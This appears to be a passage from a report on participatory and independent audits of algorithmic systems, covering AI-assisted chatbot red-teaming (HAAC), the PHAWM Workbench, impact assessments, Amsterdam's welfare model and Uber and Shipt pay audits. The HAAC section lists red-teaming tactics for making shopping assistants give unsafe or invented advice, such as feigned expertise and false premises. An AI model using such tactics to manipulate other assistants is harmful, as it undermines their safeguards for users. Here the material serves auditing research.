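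After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to send it a new comment to check whether it still has the faults the 17 participants found. IndieLabel reads Perspective's scores from a saved file, so it could keep running, but its users would be auditing a discontinued product.

Auditors' ratings should remain useful if a publisher adopts another filter, because the auditors judged the comments, not Perspective. Someone could run the same comments through the new filter and compare its scores with the predictions IndieLabel has already made, without asking the auditors to start again.

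### Dividing the work with AI agents

Projection works when a system gives each item a score that a person could also give. Stanford HAI mentions that it could also be used on feeds that rank posts and software that rates job applicants. But a chatbot's advice to a shopper isn't a score, and an auditor has no fixed list of replies to sample. To test a chatbot, someone has to think of things to say to it and read its replies.

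Software can do all of the testing. In automated red-teaming, one AI model writes messages meant to make another misbehave, scores the replies and changes its approach. Park and colleagues point out that such systems are fast but can overlook harms specific to one field, and may have the same blind spots as the model they are testing.

Other tools leave the person in charge and help with one part of the job. Park and colleagues give two examples for image generators. MIRAGE shows pictures from several models side by side, and Vipera, which Huang, Deng and colleagues tested, combines a visual layout with a language model's suggestions about what to examine next.

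Park and colleagues wanted to decide how much an AI agent should do at each step of an audit. They took the steps from WeAudit and discussed the division of labour with three industry practitioners in 15 sessions over four months. They call the result Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC).

| Step | What the AI agent does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | The scenario generator suggests messages to send | The auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
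| Inspect | Nothing | The auditor reads the reply and decides whether to go on |
| Reflect | The detector flags possible failures | The auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Report | The report generator writes a draft | The auditor edits and submits it |
| Synthesise | The synthesizer groups the finished reports | Nothing |
| Review | Nothing | Practitioners decide which findings matter |

The researchers built a version for testing shopping assistants. The auditor can describe an imaginary shopper, a product and the kind of failure to look for. The scenario generator then offers three messages, each with a sentence on what it might expose. It draws on a list of strategies from earlier red-teaming research, such as claiming professional expertise, building a false statement into a question, appealing for sympathy, or making the same request as two different kinds of customer.

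When the conversation ends, the detector checks all of it for eight types of failure, including unsafe recommendations, invented product details, bias, mishandled personal data and unwarranted certainty. It could flag a claim that a herbal supplement helps to control blood pressure. Park and colleagues wanted to separate noticing a problem from judging it, because a harmful claim may take up one sentence of an otherwise sensible reply and a tired auditor can easily miss it. The detector points to the passage, and the auditor is supposed to decide whether it is a failure.

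HAAC brought back the kind of category list that WeAudit's designers had dropped, partly so that the synthesizer could sort large numbers of reports. But the detector has to assign every failure it finds to one of the eight types, so it will misclassify or miss a harm that nobody anticipated.

### What changed when students had help

The 71 students who tested the system in February 2026 came from one university course, and most had never done red-teaming. Each worked for 12 minutes with the three agents that help during an audit and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the agents. Comparing each student's results with and without the agents removes the effect of differences in ability, and varying the order evens out the effect of practice.

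Students elicited a failure on an average of 4.0% of their attempts without the agents and 14.2% with them. In total, 11 of 248 unassisted attempts succeeded, compared with 51 of 310 assisted ones. Students averaged less than one extra attempt with help, so most of the improvement came from a higher success rate. However, only 30 students did better with the agents, while six did worse and 35 elicited no failures in either session.

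The average number of strategies per student also rose from 2.5 to 3.3, and the average number of product categories from 2.5 to 3.1. The number of failure types students looked for barely changed.

The class as a whole gained less from the help than individual students did. Even without it, the 71 students together tried every strategy on the list. But only two tried to extract private information, for example, and a random group of ten students would have missed that approach about three times in four. With help, at least four students tried each strategy. The scenario generator is therefore likely to matter more to a small campaign group than to a platform with hundreds of volunteers, who would probably try every strategy without it.

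Twenty-one students ignored the generator's suggestions, 33 sent only suggested messages, and the other 17 sent both suggested messages and their own. The suggested messages succeeded 19.1% of the time and the students' own messages 12.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The students' own messages did surprisingly well, given that messages students wrote themselves had succeeded only 4.4% of the time in the unassisted sessions. Park and colleagues think that seeing the suggestions may have taught students how to write better ones. Several students described something like that, including one who said it became easier to come up with prompts "once I got the hang of it".

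Another possible explanation is that the agents changed how students judged the replies, since the detector and the report generator also worked on conversations that students had started with their own messages. A student might call a reply a failure after the detector flagged it, even if they would otherwise have found it acceptable. Some of these changes would be false alarms, but others would be corrections, since one student said the detector had caught safety problems they could not have caught themselves. To tell whether the attacks were better or the students' standards had changed, someone would have to judge the same replies without knowing which session they came from.

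### How the study counted a success

Park and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the student concluded that it was one, and no outside expert judged the replies. They used another AI model, GPT-5.2, to find the student's conclusion in the notes and final report, and told it not to form its own. If the notes were ambiguous, they counted the attempt as a success.

In the assisted sessions, the student's report was usually an AI draft, and students submitted 150 of the 160 drafts unchanged. The report generator wrote them after receiving the detector's verdict, so GPT-5.2 may sometimes have attributed the detector's conclusion to the student. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the higher success rate may partly reflect how students interpreted the replies. They suggest that in future studies, experts should judge the conversations without knowing which session each came from.

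If students had just passed on the detector's verdicts, though, the success rate would have been far higher. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, but only 51 counted as successes. Park and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Over-flagging probably accounts for some of it. One student complained that the detector "wanted to over report", and another that it marked safe conversations as unsafe for trivial reasons. The detector also looked for any of eight kinds of fault, whereas the success count depended on whether the student thought the attack had worked. If an assistant refused a dangerous request but sounded too certain about the product it recommended instead, the student would record a failed attack and the detector could still flag the conversation.

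The labels are harder to explain. On 264 of the 275 flagged attempts (96%), the student recorded the same category of failure as the detector. Most of these attempts did not count as successes, even though the matching labels look like agreement that the assistant had failed.

In the unassisted sessions, where no detector could influence them, students rated 35 attempts as high or critical in severity, though only 11 had succeeded. Some students apparently used the labels to describe the danger they were testing for, regardless of how the assistant responded. If they did the same in the assisted sessions, the 96% would often mean only that the student and the detector had named the same subject.

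The reports fit this explanation. The detector did not flag 35 of the attempts, so at least 125 of the 160 reports must involve a reply that it flagged. Since there were only 51 successes, many of the drafts that students left unedited must have said the assistant responded well, unless the students' separate notes contradicted them. The report generator had instructions to explain what the assistant did wrong "or right", so it could have written such a draft despite a flag.

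All this makes the 96% weaker evidence of blind acceptance than it first appears. It also means that a developer who sorted the reports by category and severity would find many conversations where nothing had gone wrong.

### Whose judgement does the audit carry?

In IndieLabel, the auditor first rates 20 comments. A model uses those ratings to predict how the auditor would rate thousands more, and the auditor then reads the examples that go into the report. The predictions may be wrong, but they are at least about this auditor's opinions, and the auditor can correct them.

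HAAC shows students the detector's assessment before asking for their own. Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think about from help that does some of the thinking for them. They put the scenario generator's suggestions in the first group, because students still had to choose a direction and read the reply. The detector and the report generator gave students finished conclusions that they could accept with a click. One student felt more connected to the reports they had written themselves, and said that with the AI "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

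The AI-drafted reports had a median length of 52 words, compared with 16 for the reports students wrote without help. Longer reports may well be more useful to a developer, but an unedited draft mostly contains what the AI model detected. Students with more time and something at stake might have edited more of the drafts.

The platform could easily change the order of the steps, asking auditors whether the assistant had failed, and why, before showing them the detector's result. The detector could still flag what they had missed, and a developer could see which judgements auditors had made on their own. This would take a little longer, but auditors would not have to write a report from scratch.

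A detector may also miss bad advice if it runs on a model similar to the one being tested. HAAC's agents all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the shopping assistant they were testing also ran on a Gemini 2.5 model. If models in that family tend to overlook some kind of bad advice, the assistant may give it and the detector may fail to flag it, leaving a student who trusted the detector with no reason to look again.

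The four practitioners who tried HAAC in the second part of the study had similar concerns. All worked at or with the same e-commerce company, and their jobs involved checking AI systems. One worried that AI-written tests would "converge upon averages" and cover a narrower range of behaviour. Others wanted to know when someone had last updated the scenario generator's strategies, and one of them said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents."

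They used a dashboard on which the synthesizer had grouped the students' reports by strategy, type of failure and product. It also showed unsuccessful attempts, so they could see how often students had tested something as well as how often it had gone wrong. Where a student's judgment differed from the detector's result, the dashboard kept both.

Given the same reports, the four practitioners looked for different things first. One looked for the most severe failures and another for the most common. A third looked for privacy, fairness and policy breaches, because her team would have to escalate even rare cases. The fourth wanted to know who had taken part in the audit and what the label "safety" covered.

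They also wanted to repeat a successful attack after a fix to check whether it had worked. To allow this, a platform has to save the whole conversation, the auditor's reason for considering it a failure, and the versions of the assistant and the auditing agents. Otherwise, a drop in reported failures could mean that the assistant improved or only that someone changed the detector.

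## What happens when the organisation that runs a system invites the audit?

Systems that make decisions about people are usually harder to access than Twitter or Stable Diffusion, where anyone could post a photograph or type a prompt. Scotland's health service, for example, uses a program called SPARRA to estimate how likely a person is to need emergency hospital care in the next year. A patient can't log in, change a detail in her own record and see how her score changes. To test a system like that, outsiders generally need the owner's help, and an owner that helps also decides whom to invite and what to show them.

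Researchers at the University of Glasgow call the person or organisation that starts such an audit the instigator. They have built a tool that divides the work between the instigator and the invited participants.

### The PHAWM Workbench

PHAWM stands for Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies, a project of seven British universities that began in May 2024 with £3.5 million in funding. It released its Workbench, a free and open-source tool, in February 2026. University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026) describes an audit in four stages:

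1. The instigator describes the AI system in plain language.
2. The instigator invites people to take part, including users of the system and people its decisions will affect.
3. Each participant identifies good or bad effects the system might have, chooses a way to measure them and decides what result would be acceptable. The system then passes or fails by that participant's criteria.
4. The instigator collects the results and can use them to draw up an action plan.

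The organisation that instigates the audit may have built the system or may be thinking of buying it. In the second case, the audit can happen before the system has harmed anyone, and a bad result does much less damage to the organisation than it would after launch.

The third stage is unusual because Workbench participants decide for themselves how to test a claim and how much bias is too much. WeAudit's users could say what was wrong with a picture, but a developer made both of those decisions. The instigator still controls the other three stages, and could weaken the audit by leaving a known problem out of the description, inviting only satisfied users, or not acting on the results.

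The method behind the tool starts with two questions, which O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson set out as a clickable diagram in *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*. Auditors first say whether the system predicts something, as SPARRA does, or generates text or pictures. They then say whether their access to it is transparent, translucent or opaque, since people who can see only the outputs need different tactics from people who can also see the data. The diagram uses "events" where most auditors would write "harms", because O'Hara and colleagues consider "harm" too subjective and because an event can also be a benefit. Participants can rate how likely each event is and how much it would matter.

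### A worked example

Suppose a health board wants to use a program like SPARRA to choose patients for a preventive phone call from their doctor. One of the people it invites to the audit cares for elderly neighbours in a poor part of the city. She suspects that people who seldom see a doctor have little in their medical records, so the program will underestimate how ill they are.

Real participants raised a concern close to hers. In late 2024 the PHAWM team held workshops on SPARRA with 12 members of the public, chosen from 96 applicants. *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that the harm the group ranked clearly highest was inaccurate scores for patients with "low resource access", which could delay their diagnoses. Participants suggested measuring this harm by comparing those patients' average score with everyone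 else's.

The carer in the example chooses a different measure. She looks at patients who did end up in hospital as an emergency and asks what share of them the program had failed to flag. Before seeing any results, she decides that the share in the poorest areas may exceed the share elsewhere by at most five percentage points. The health board runs the program on old records, in which it already knows who went to hospital. These are the invented results:

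| | Poorest areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Average predicted risk | 12% | 12% |
| Patients admitted as an emergency | 300 (15%) | 800 (10%) |
| Admitted patients the program had not flagged | 120 (40%) | 240 (30%) |

The gap is ten points, so the program fails her test. It has the fault she was worried about, but it would have passed the simpler test suggested in the workshops because the average scores are identical. Equal scores are fair only if the two groups are equally ill, and here they aren't. The program underestimates the risk in poor areas by three points and overestimates it elsewhere by two.

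The result is also less certain than it looks, because there were only 300 admissions in the poorest areas. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 16 points, so the carer might want to see a second year's records.

A family doctor invited to the same audit worries about wasted calls and requires that at least 40% of flagged patients are later admitted. The program flagged 1,500 people, of whom 740 (49%) were admitted, so it passes this test after failing the first. The health board could note that opinions differed and go ahead, or it could lower the score at which the program flags people in the poorest areas. If that meant flagging 100 more patients to catch 15 more admissions, the gap would shrink to five points and the doctor's figure would fall only to 47%. Both participants would then be satisfied, though a third person might object to a program that treats patients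 differently according to where they live.

The example assumes that the health board can sort its patients by area. The workshop participants wanted to use income or employment status, but SPARRA's data includes neither. Area is a rough substitute that would miss poor people living in prosperous areas. Di Campli San Vito and colleagues conclude that developers may have to collect more data before they can measure some harms.

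### What the workshops found

The project appears not to have published an evaluation of the finished Workbench. Its studies so far cover the workshops that shaped the tool, and they suggest that most people will find the third stage hard.

The largest study involved 17 people, including patient representatives, teachers and parents. They examined SPARRA and the School Attachment Monitor, a prototype that analyses recordings of young children to help psychologists understand their bonds with their caregivers. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston, 2026) reports that participants came up with effects missing from existing lists of AI harms, but needed help to measure them. *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (University of Glasgow, 2026) adds that step-by-step prompts and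 examples of earlier metrics made the task easier. WeAudit's designers had found that examples help beginners but also narrow what they look for. Examples of metrics could have the same effect, and a participant who copied the comparison of average scores would repeat its flaw.

These participants also felt constrained by the choice between pass and fail, and asked for a third option for effects that fit neither. The February release still describes a pass or a fail, though the team continues to refine the tool.

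Another PHAWM study points to a problem that better prompts may not solve. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to audit a search engine that could rank Wikipedia articles using either BM25, which matches keywords, or MonoT5, a neural network that takes more account of meaning. For the query "famous doctor", MonoT5 scored a perfect 1 on a standard measure of how well a search engine puts relevant results first, and BM25 scored 0.09. The researchers had also tampered with one of the rankings to see if anyone would notice. Participants had come to trust the more capable system, which made them less critical, so they did not detect the manipulation.

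People choose metrics to test for problems they already suspect. A system that makes a good impression raises fewer suspicions, so it may face easier tests.

The PHAWM team also plans a certification scheme, which would make the choice of measure matter more. The Digital Humanities Institute's project page, *Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies*, lists "fairwashing" among the problems to be solved, meaning that an organisation can make a system look fair by choosing a flattering measure. Letting participants choose the measure is a good defence, but a weaker one if they don't know which measures favour the system, or if the organisation can quote the passes and leave out the fails. A certificate would be more informative if it listed each participant's criterion next to the result.

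### Testing a model without seeing inside it

PHAWM participants depend on the instigator for nearly everything they know about the system. An earlier project tried to give outsiders a direct connection to the model. Fernandes (2021) built a prototype website for this in *Audit AI*, a master's thesis at NOVA University Lisbon with a supervisor from the research institute Fraunhofer Portugal.

His first design asked companies to upload their algorithms as program files. The developers and auditors he interviewed told him that few companies would agree, because they would be handing over intellectual property. One interviewee suggested using an API instead, which lets one program send data to another and get an answer back. The company could then keep the model on its own computers.

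In the finished prototype, a developer fills in a page describing what the algorithm is for and what kind of data it accepts, and enters the address of the company's API. An auditor picks the algorithm from a list and uploads a file. The website sends the file to the API and notifies the auditor when the result is ready to download. The auditor never sees the code or the API's address.

This is enough for the kind of test Twitter's users wanted to run. An auditor could send in two photographs that differ in one respect and compare the results. Auditors also bring their own data, so the company can't restrict them to cases it knows the model handles well.

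The auditor can't see the data the company used to train the model. One developer pointed out that the auditor's test cases might overlap with it. A model often does unusually well on examples it has already seen, so the overlap could make it look better than it is. The auditor also can't tell from the model's answers what the company does with them. One firm might reject an application over a score of 0.7, while another might take no action.

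An auditor whom Fernandes interviewed raised a more serious doubt. People audit companies because they don't fully trust them, the auditor argued, so they have little reason to trust a company to connect the model it really uses. A company could connect a cleaned-up version and get a good result. Auditors could check by sending the same inputs through the company's public service and comparing the answers, but only if it has one. Another interviewee noted that the owner of a connected model knows an audit is under way, and placed the platform "somewhat in between" an internal audit and an external one.

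Fernandes connected one algorithm, Microsoft's Computer Vision service, and wrote the connecting software himself. The demonstration showed that the website worked, but not that companies would volunteer their models. He evaluated the website by sending his interviewees a video. The four who gave feedback liked the design, but three of them wanted to submit many inputs at once. The Microsoft connection accepted one file at a time, so an auditor repeating one of Twitter's 10,000-pair comparisons would have needed 10,000 requests. One researcher also wanted a way to measure differences between groups, which the auditor would have to do elsewhere.

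Audit AI is better suited to a data scientist than to the people a system affects. A job applicant who suspects that screening software is unfair probably doesn't have a few hundred comparable CVs, and the website offered no help in finding them or in interpreting the answers.

### Inviting people to question the plan

An audit of outputs also comes too late to address some objections. An algorithmic impact assessment estimates the likely effects of a system on people, preferably before it is in general use. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, set up its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab (AIMLab) to find out how such assessments work when affected people take part. It ran pilots with a city government, a charity and a company.

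San José, California, was driving a vehicle with cameras through one of its districts so that compancould train software to recognise potholes and dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. The city's privacy office invited AIMLab to gather residents' views. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many participants worked for immigrant rights, while the city itself contacted organisations for homeless people. Residents asked whether the city would use the software to help people in vehicles find housing or to punish them, and whether it was doing enough about the rents that had left people living in vehicles.

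During the assessment, The Guardian ran a front-page story on the pilot that raised many of the same concerns. Young and Kneese write that after the public reaction to the article, the city dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments as targets and concentrated on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

The city's later statements cast doubt on how complete the change was. The City of San José's *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), published a month before Young and Kneese's article, describes the pilot's software as trained to spot "parking violations, illegal dumping, potholes, and lived-in vehicles". *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (Dorsey, 2025) also names lived-in vehicles among the things the city wanted to keep off its roads. The city's press release may repeat an old description of the project,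 but a resident would not find a clear answer in it about what the cameras were for.

In South Africa, the charity Kwanele (now Gender Rights in Tech) helps survivors of gender-based violence. Its staff couldn't answer messages at all hours, so it developed Zuzi, a chatbot based on GPT-4, to explain the law and direct people to services. Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025) describes two workshops with 27 participants, including eight social workers and service providers, six survivors and two police officers. In the first workshop, participants made up a story about a character called T who turns to the chatbot for help, which let survivors draw on what they knew without having to talk about themselves. In the second, they tried Zuzi with characters and questions of their own.

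Participants found faults that someone without their experience could easily have missed. The chatbot, Zuzi, told users not to share personal details and then asked for their location. An abuser might check the phone and find the conversation. Advice to "talk to someone you trust" sounded condescending to people who had nobody, and one participant said the chatbot's questions felt like a police interrogation. Others liked Zuzi, and one compared it to "an older sister with legal knowledge". Some doubted that AI was the right tool for such a situation.

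Kwanele was mainly interested in comments it could pass to its developers. It promised to improve the formatting, correct the definitions of abuse and consent, and look into asking for less location data, but it made no formal changes during the assessment. Data & Society notes that the developers may not have been ready for the deeper question of whether to use a chatbot for this purpose. The workshops also left out rural survivors and children, though many of the test scenarios involved a child in crisis.

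**San Francisco.** The third host was a company that puts customers in touch with psychics and life coaches. It was developing Zenith, a chatbot with several personalities that offered tarot readings, astrology and help with stress. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes the participants as 28 undergraduates, mostly from one media studies course, whom the researchers chose because they resembled the intended customers. The students worried about becoming dependent on the chatbot, about who could read their conversations, and about what it would do if someone mentioned self-harm. Yet they were often more comfortable telling private things to the chatbot than to a stranger.

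The company treated the workshops as free product testing. It kept refining the chatbot's personalities and planned to let users unlock new ones over time to keep them coming back, although dependency was one of the students' main worries. Nobody consulted the psychics, who might lose work to the chatbot.

Zenith's product manager still found the assessment useful. Colleagues had dismissed warnings about a product aimed at young people, and the manager could now cite professional documentation of the risks in internal arguments. An invited audit can strengthen the position of people inside the organisation who already agree with it, even when their managers don't.

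Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that in all three places, participants without technical training questioned whether automation was appropriate for the problem. The hosts found comments on how the system worked easier to use, perhaps partly because each host had already chosen a technology and started building or testing it. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written with a coalition of public agencies, tells government staff to consult people before they adopt a system.

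### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted affected people before it tried out its welfare AI system, and tested it for bias more carefully than most cities would. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) came out of a joint investigation of the case by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

Smart Check was a model that checked welfare applications for signs of error or fraud and marked some applicants for investigation. The city hoped it would be fairer than caseworkers and lead to fewer needless investigations. The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose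 workings people could inspect.

The city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed it, but the city went ahead with the pilot. Members feared discrimination and worried about what such a system could do to people whose lives were already precarious. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters that they had distrusted the plan from the start.

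It had already found one of the problems the council feared. The developers trained the model on past investigations, and the first version wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. To correct this, they gave less weight to past errors by applicants with a non-Western background and more weight to those by other applicants. In tests on old data, the two groups were then about equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

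In 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for three months. The bias returned, but this time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, possibly because the developers had balanced it on people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate, who may not resemble everyone who applies. The model was also no better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The city ended the project that year.

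Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because it performed badly, so the council got the outcome it wanted. But part of the council's case didn't depend on performance, and even a perfect test result wouldn't have answered it. A model that demonstrably treats migrants fairly should reassure someone whose only fear is that it won't, but no error rate will change the mind of someone who thinks a city shouldn't use software to look for suspects among people asking for help. Had the pilot gone well, Amsterdam would probably have kept Smart Check, and council members who held that view would still have objected.

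The city's defenders could reply that someone has to check applications, and that caseworkers have biases too. This is a strong reply to people who object only to the software, but a weaker one to people who think the city already investigates too many applicants, because choosing applicants more fairly wouldn't in itself reduce the number investigated.

Some objections to a system grow stronger as it performs better. San José reported that its software identified potholes with 97% accuracy, which benefits cyclists. A resident who feared that the city would use the cameras to clear people out of the vehicles they live in would not want the software to identify those vehicles as accurately.

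Organisations that invite audits tend to ask about performance, since that is what their developers can improve. The Workbench lets participants set their own criteria, but each criterion needs a measurement and a threshold. The carer in the health example could fail the program for missing too many patients in poor areas. If she thought the health board should spend the money on another nurse instead, she would have nothing to measure. An instigator could ask participants whether it should go ahead at all before anyone chooses a metric, and say in advance what it will do if most of them say no.

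## What can people find out when the company does not cooperate?

Unlike Amsterdam and San José, which asked people about their systems, Uber did not ask its British drivers to examine the software that has set their pay trip by trip since 2023. The drivers couldn't test it the way users tested Twitter's image cropping, because nobody can repeat a journey with a different driver to see whether the pay changes. But every trip leaves a record, and people who gather enough records can look for patterns without the company's help.

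In data donation, people hand over their own records from a service so that others can pool and analyse them. Getting the records is often the hard part, because the company holds them. Uber drivers used privacy law to get theirs, while American delivery workers sent screenshots by text message. People who have no record of what a system did to them have to give evidence in other ways, such as interviews.

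### Getting the records out of Uber

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and British law both give people the right to request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. These data subject access requests don't need the company's consent, though the company can make the process slow. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France until 2019, says in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that Uber refused his requests or only partly met them.

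Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit run by the former Uber driver James Farrar, makes these requests on behalf of drivers and goes to court when companies resist. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that Uber could not cite trade secrets to withhold information that would explain an algorithm's decisions. Uber failed to comply, and that October the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

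For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues audited Uber's pay in the UK using records the group had obtained. The University of Oxford researchers worked with the group for two years, and two of them regularly spent days in its office. Each driver signed a statement allowing the group to request data in their name. Uber typically sent back 40 to 45 files per driver, which few people could have understood without help.

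The researchers wrote software to clean and join the files. It ran on a laptop that stayed in the group's office, where only one senior staff member could use it. Before the researchers received the pooled data, the software removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's Uber ID with a code. The final dataset covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

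### What the drivers wanted to measure

Binns and colleagues drew simple charts from the records and discussed them with organisers and drivers, including 15 drivers at one session. The drivers' comments determined what the audit measured.

Drivers were particularly interested in whether their monthly pay was rising or falling, which could help them decide whether to keep driving for Uber. Pay per hour is harder to measure because it depends on what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted time spent logged in and waiting for a job. The audit used both definitions, and one chart showed hourly pay under each. The chart confused some drivers at first, but most came to value it, and the tribunal's version became known as "the real line".

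The drivers also wanted to know how much of each fare Uber kept. It used to keep a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%, so a higher fare always meant higher pay. Under the new system, dynamic pricing, Uber sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, and it removed the passenger's price from drivers' weekly statements. One driver asked a passenger and learned that she had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32, but Uber has since banned drivers from asking.

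An access request returns only the data the company chose to record, in its own categories. Uber's files were still detailed enough to reconstruct waiting time, and Uber could not decide whether the audit counted it, whereas an owner that invites an audit can leave such a measure out.

### Lower pay, mostly because of waiting

Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell by either definition in the year after dynamic pricing began:

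| Time counted as work | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From accepting a job to drop-off (Uber) | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| All time logged in and available (tribunal) | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |

The share of their time that drivers spent on jobs fell from roughly 60% to 53% (the second row divided by the first). Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, which Uber's definition leaves out. All these figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

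The averages include new drivers, who tended to earn more. Among the 114 drivers with records for every month in the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The drivers who did better had accepted a slightly larger share of the jobs they were offered.

Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay. Drivers at the session complained that Uber had recruited thousands of new drivers, which could have lengthened the waits under any pricing system. Passenger demand and traffic may have changed too.

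Drivers also said they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another year from details such as distance and time of day. A score of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean predictions no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips.

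The evidence for this apparent complete break is the weakest part of the study, because the results are too erratic to show much either way. If dynamic pricing had made the drivers' old knowledge useless, a model trained on 2017 data should have failed on later years, but it scored 0.79 on 2023 and 0.83 on 2024. Models trained on several other years did fail.

### How much of the fare Uber keeps

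Uber's files had no trip numbers, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by the time of each transaction. They also had no usable fares for the year before dynamic pricing, because the field that had shown the passenger's price began to show something else in February 2022. This gap is less serious because Uber publicly advertised a 25% commission until it introduced dynamic pricing.

After the change, Uber's average cut was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Those loss-making trips pull the average down but barely affect the median.

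The study found that Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares, so its earnings can increase even if its average cut per trip stays the same. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it has kept £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%.

Binns and colleagues tried to capture this by calculating how much Uber had left, after paying the driver, for each hour a driver spent on trips. This amount rose 38%, from £8.47 in the period up to February 2022 to £11.70 in the period from March 2023. They adjusted hourly pay for inflation but don't say whether they adjusted these figures. Prices rose quickly in those years, so the real increase was probably a good deal smaller.

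### What 258 volunteers can show

The 258 drivers chose to join a group that campaigns against Uber's pay practices, and the researchers acknowledge that these drivers may have had more problems with Uber than most. A random sample of the same size could estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers who lost pay.

If drivers who lost pay were more likely to sign up, the audit could greatly overstate how many drivers lost pay. For example, if half of all drivers had lost pay, and they were four times as likely to sign up as the others, 80% of the volunteers would have lost pay, close to the 82% the audit found. The audit's 1.5 million trips don't correct for this, because they all come from the same 258 people.

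The researchers compared their volunteers with other data on drivers and found a similar split between men and women. The volunteers were slightly younger than drivers in a 2019 study based on Uber's own records, with 58% under 40 compared with 52%. This is reassuring about age and sex, but it does not show whether people with falling pay were more likely to join. The group could check this by separately analysing drivers who had joined before dynamic pricing began, since they could not have signed up because of it.

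Some findings don't depend on which drivers volunteered. If Uber took more than half the fare on some trips in this sample, that is enough to show that it sometimes takes that much. Drivers whose own pay fell also don't need a representative sample to know it. The sample is weakest as evidence of how many drivers across the country are worse off.

### Uber's reply

Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that some claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It said that the percentage it kept, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years, and that drivers see what they will earn before they accept a trip. TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) quotes Uber as saying that British drivers took home more than £1 billion from January to March 2025, up on the year before.

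Uber's point about its percentage is partly right, since the study also found an average of 25%. The BBC's report gave only the rise to 29%, without saying this was the median. Uber also calculates its share differently, by subtracting discounts to passengers and charges such as London's congestion fee. But the £1 billion in total earnings doesn't contradict the finding on hourly pay, because the total can rise when more people drive or drivers work longer. Uber has the records of all its drivers and could publish an hourly figure that includes waiting time.

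The audit was independent of Uber but not of the drivers' campaign. Worker Info Exchange used the findings to call for a ban on dynamic pay. It also estimated that British drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year. According to TaxiPoint, the group assumed that Uber's commission had risen from 20% to 30%, as it had globally. The audit found no such rise in the UK.

### Screenshots by text message

The United States has no national equivalent of the GDPR, so workers there have had to find other ways to collect their records. In 2020 the grocery delivery company Shipt was replacing a simple pay formula, $5 per order plus 7.5% of the customer's bill, with a system it didn't fully explain. Workers who suspected a pay cut began sending screenshots of their pay histories to organisers, who typed the figures into a spreadsheet.

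In *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe the tool they built with these organisers and the non-profit Coworker.org to automate this. Organisers preferred a text-message service to a website because many of the workers had no computer. Workers texted screenshots to the Shipt Calculator, which read the figures from them. Anyone who had sent in at least ten orders could then text "PAY" to find out what they would have earned under the old formula.

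Because the old formula was public, Calacci and Pentland could calculate what each order would have paid under it. For one order totaling $187.55, the worker received $14.00 but would have received $19.07 under the old formula. Binns and colleagues had to compare different trips from different years, but Calacci and Pentland could compare actual pay with the old pay for the same order, so changes in demand or in the workforce couldn't explain the difference.

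The software that read the screenshots sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 payment into $6, which would look like a severe pay cut. Calacci and Pentland removed orders whose figures didn't add up, unusually large orders, and workers who had sent in fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

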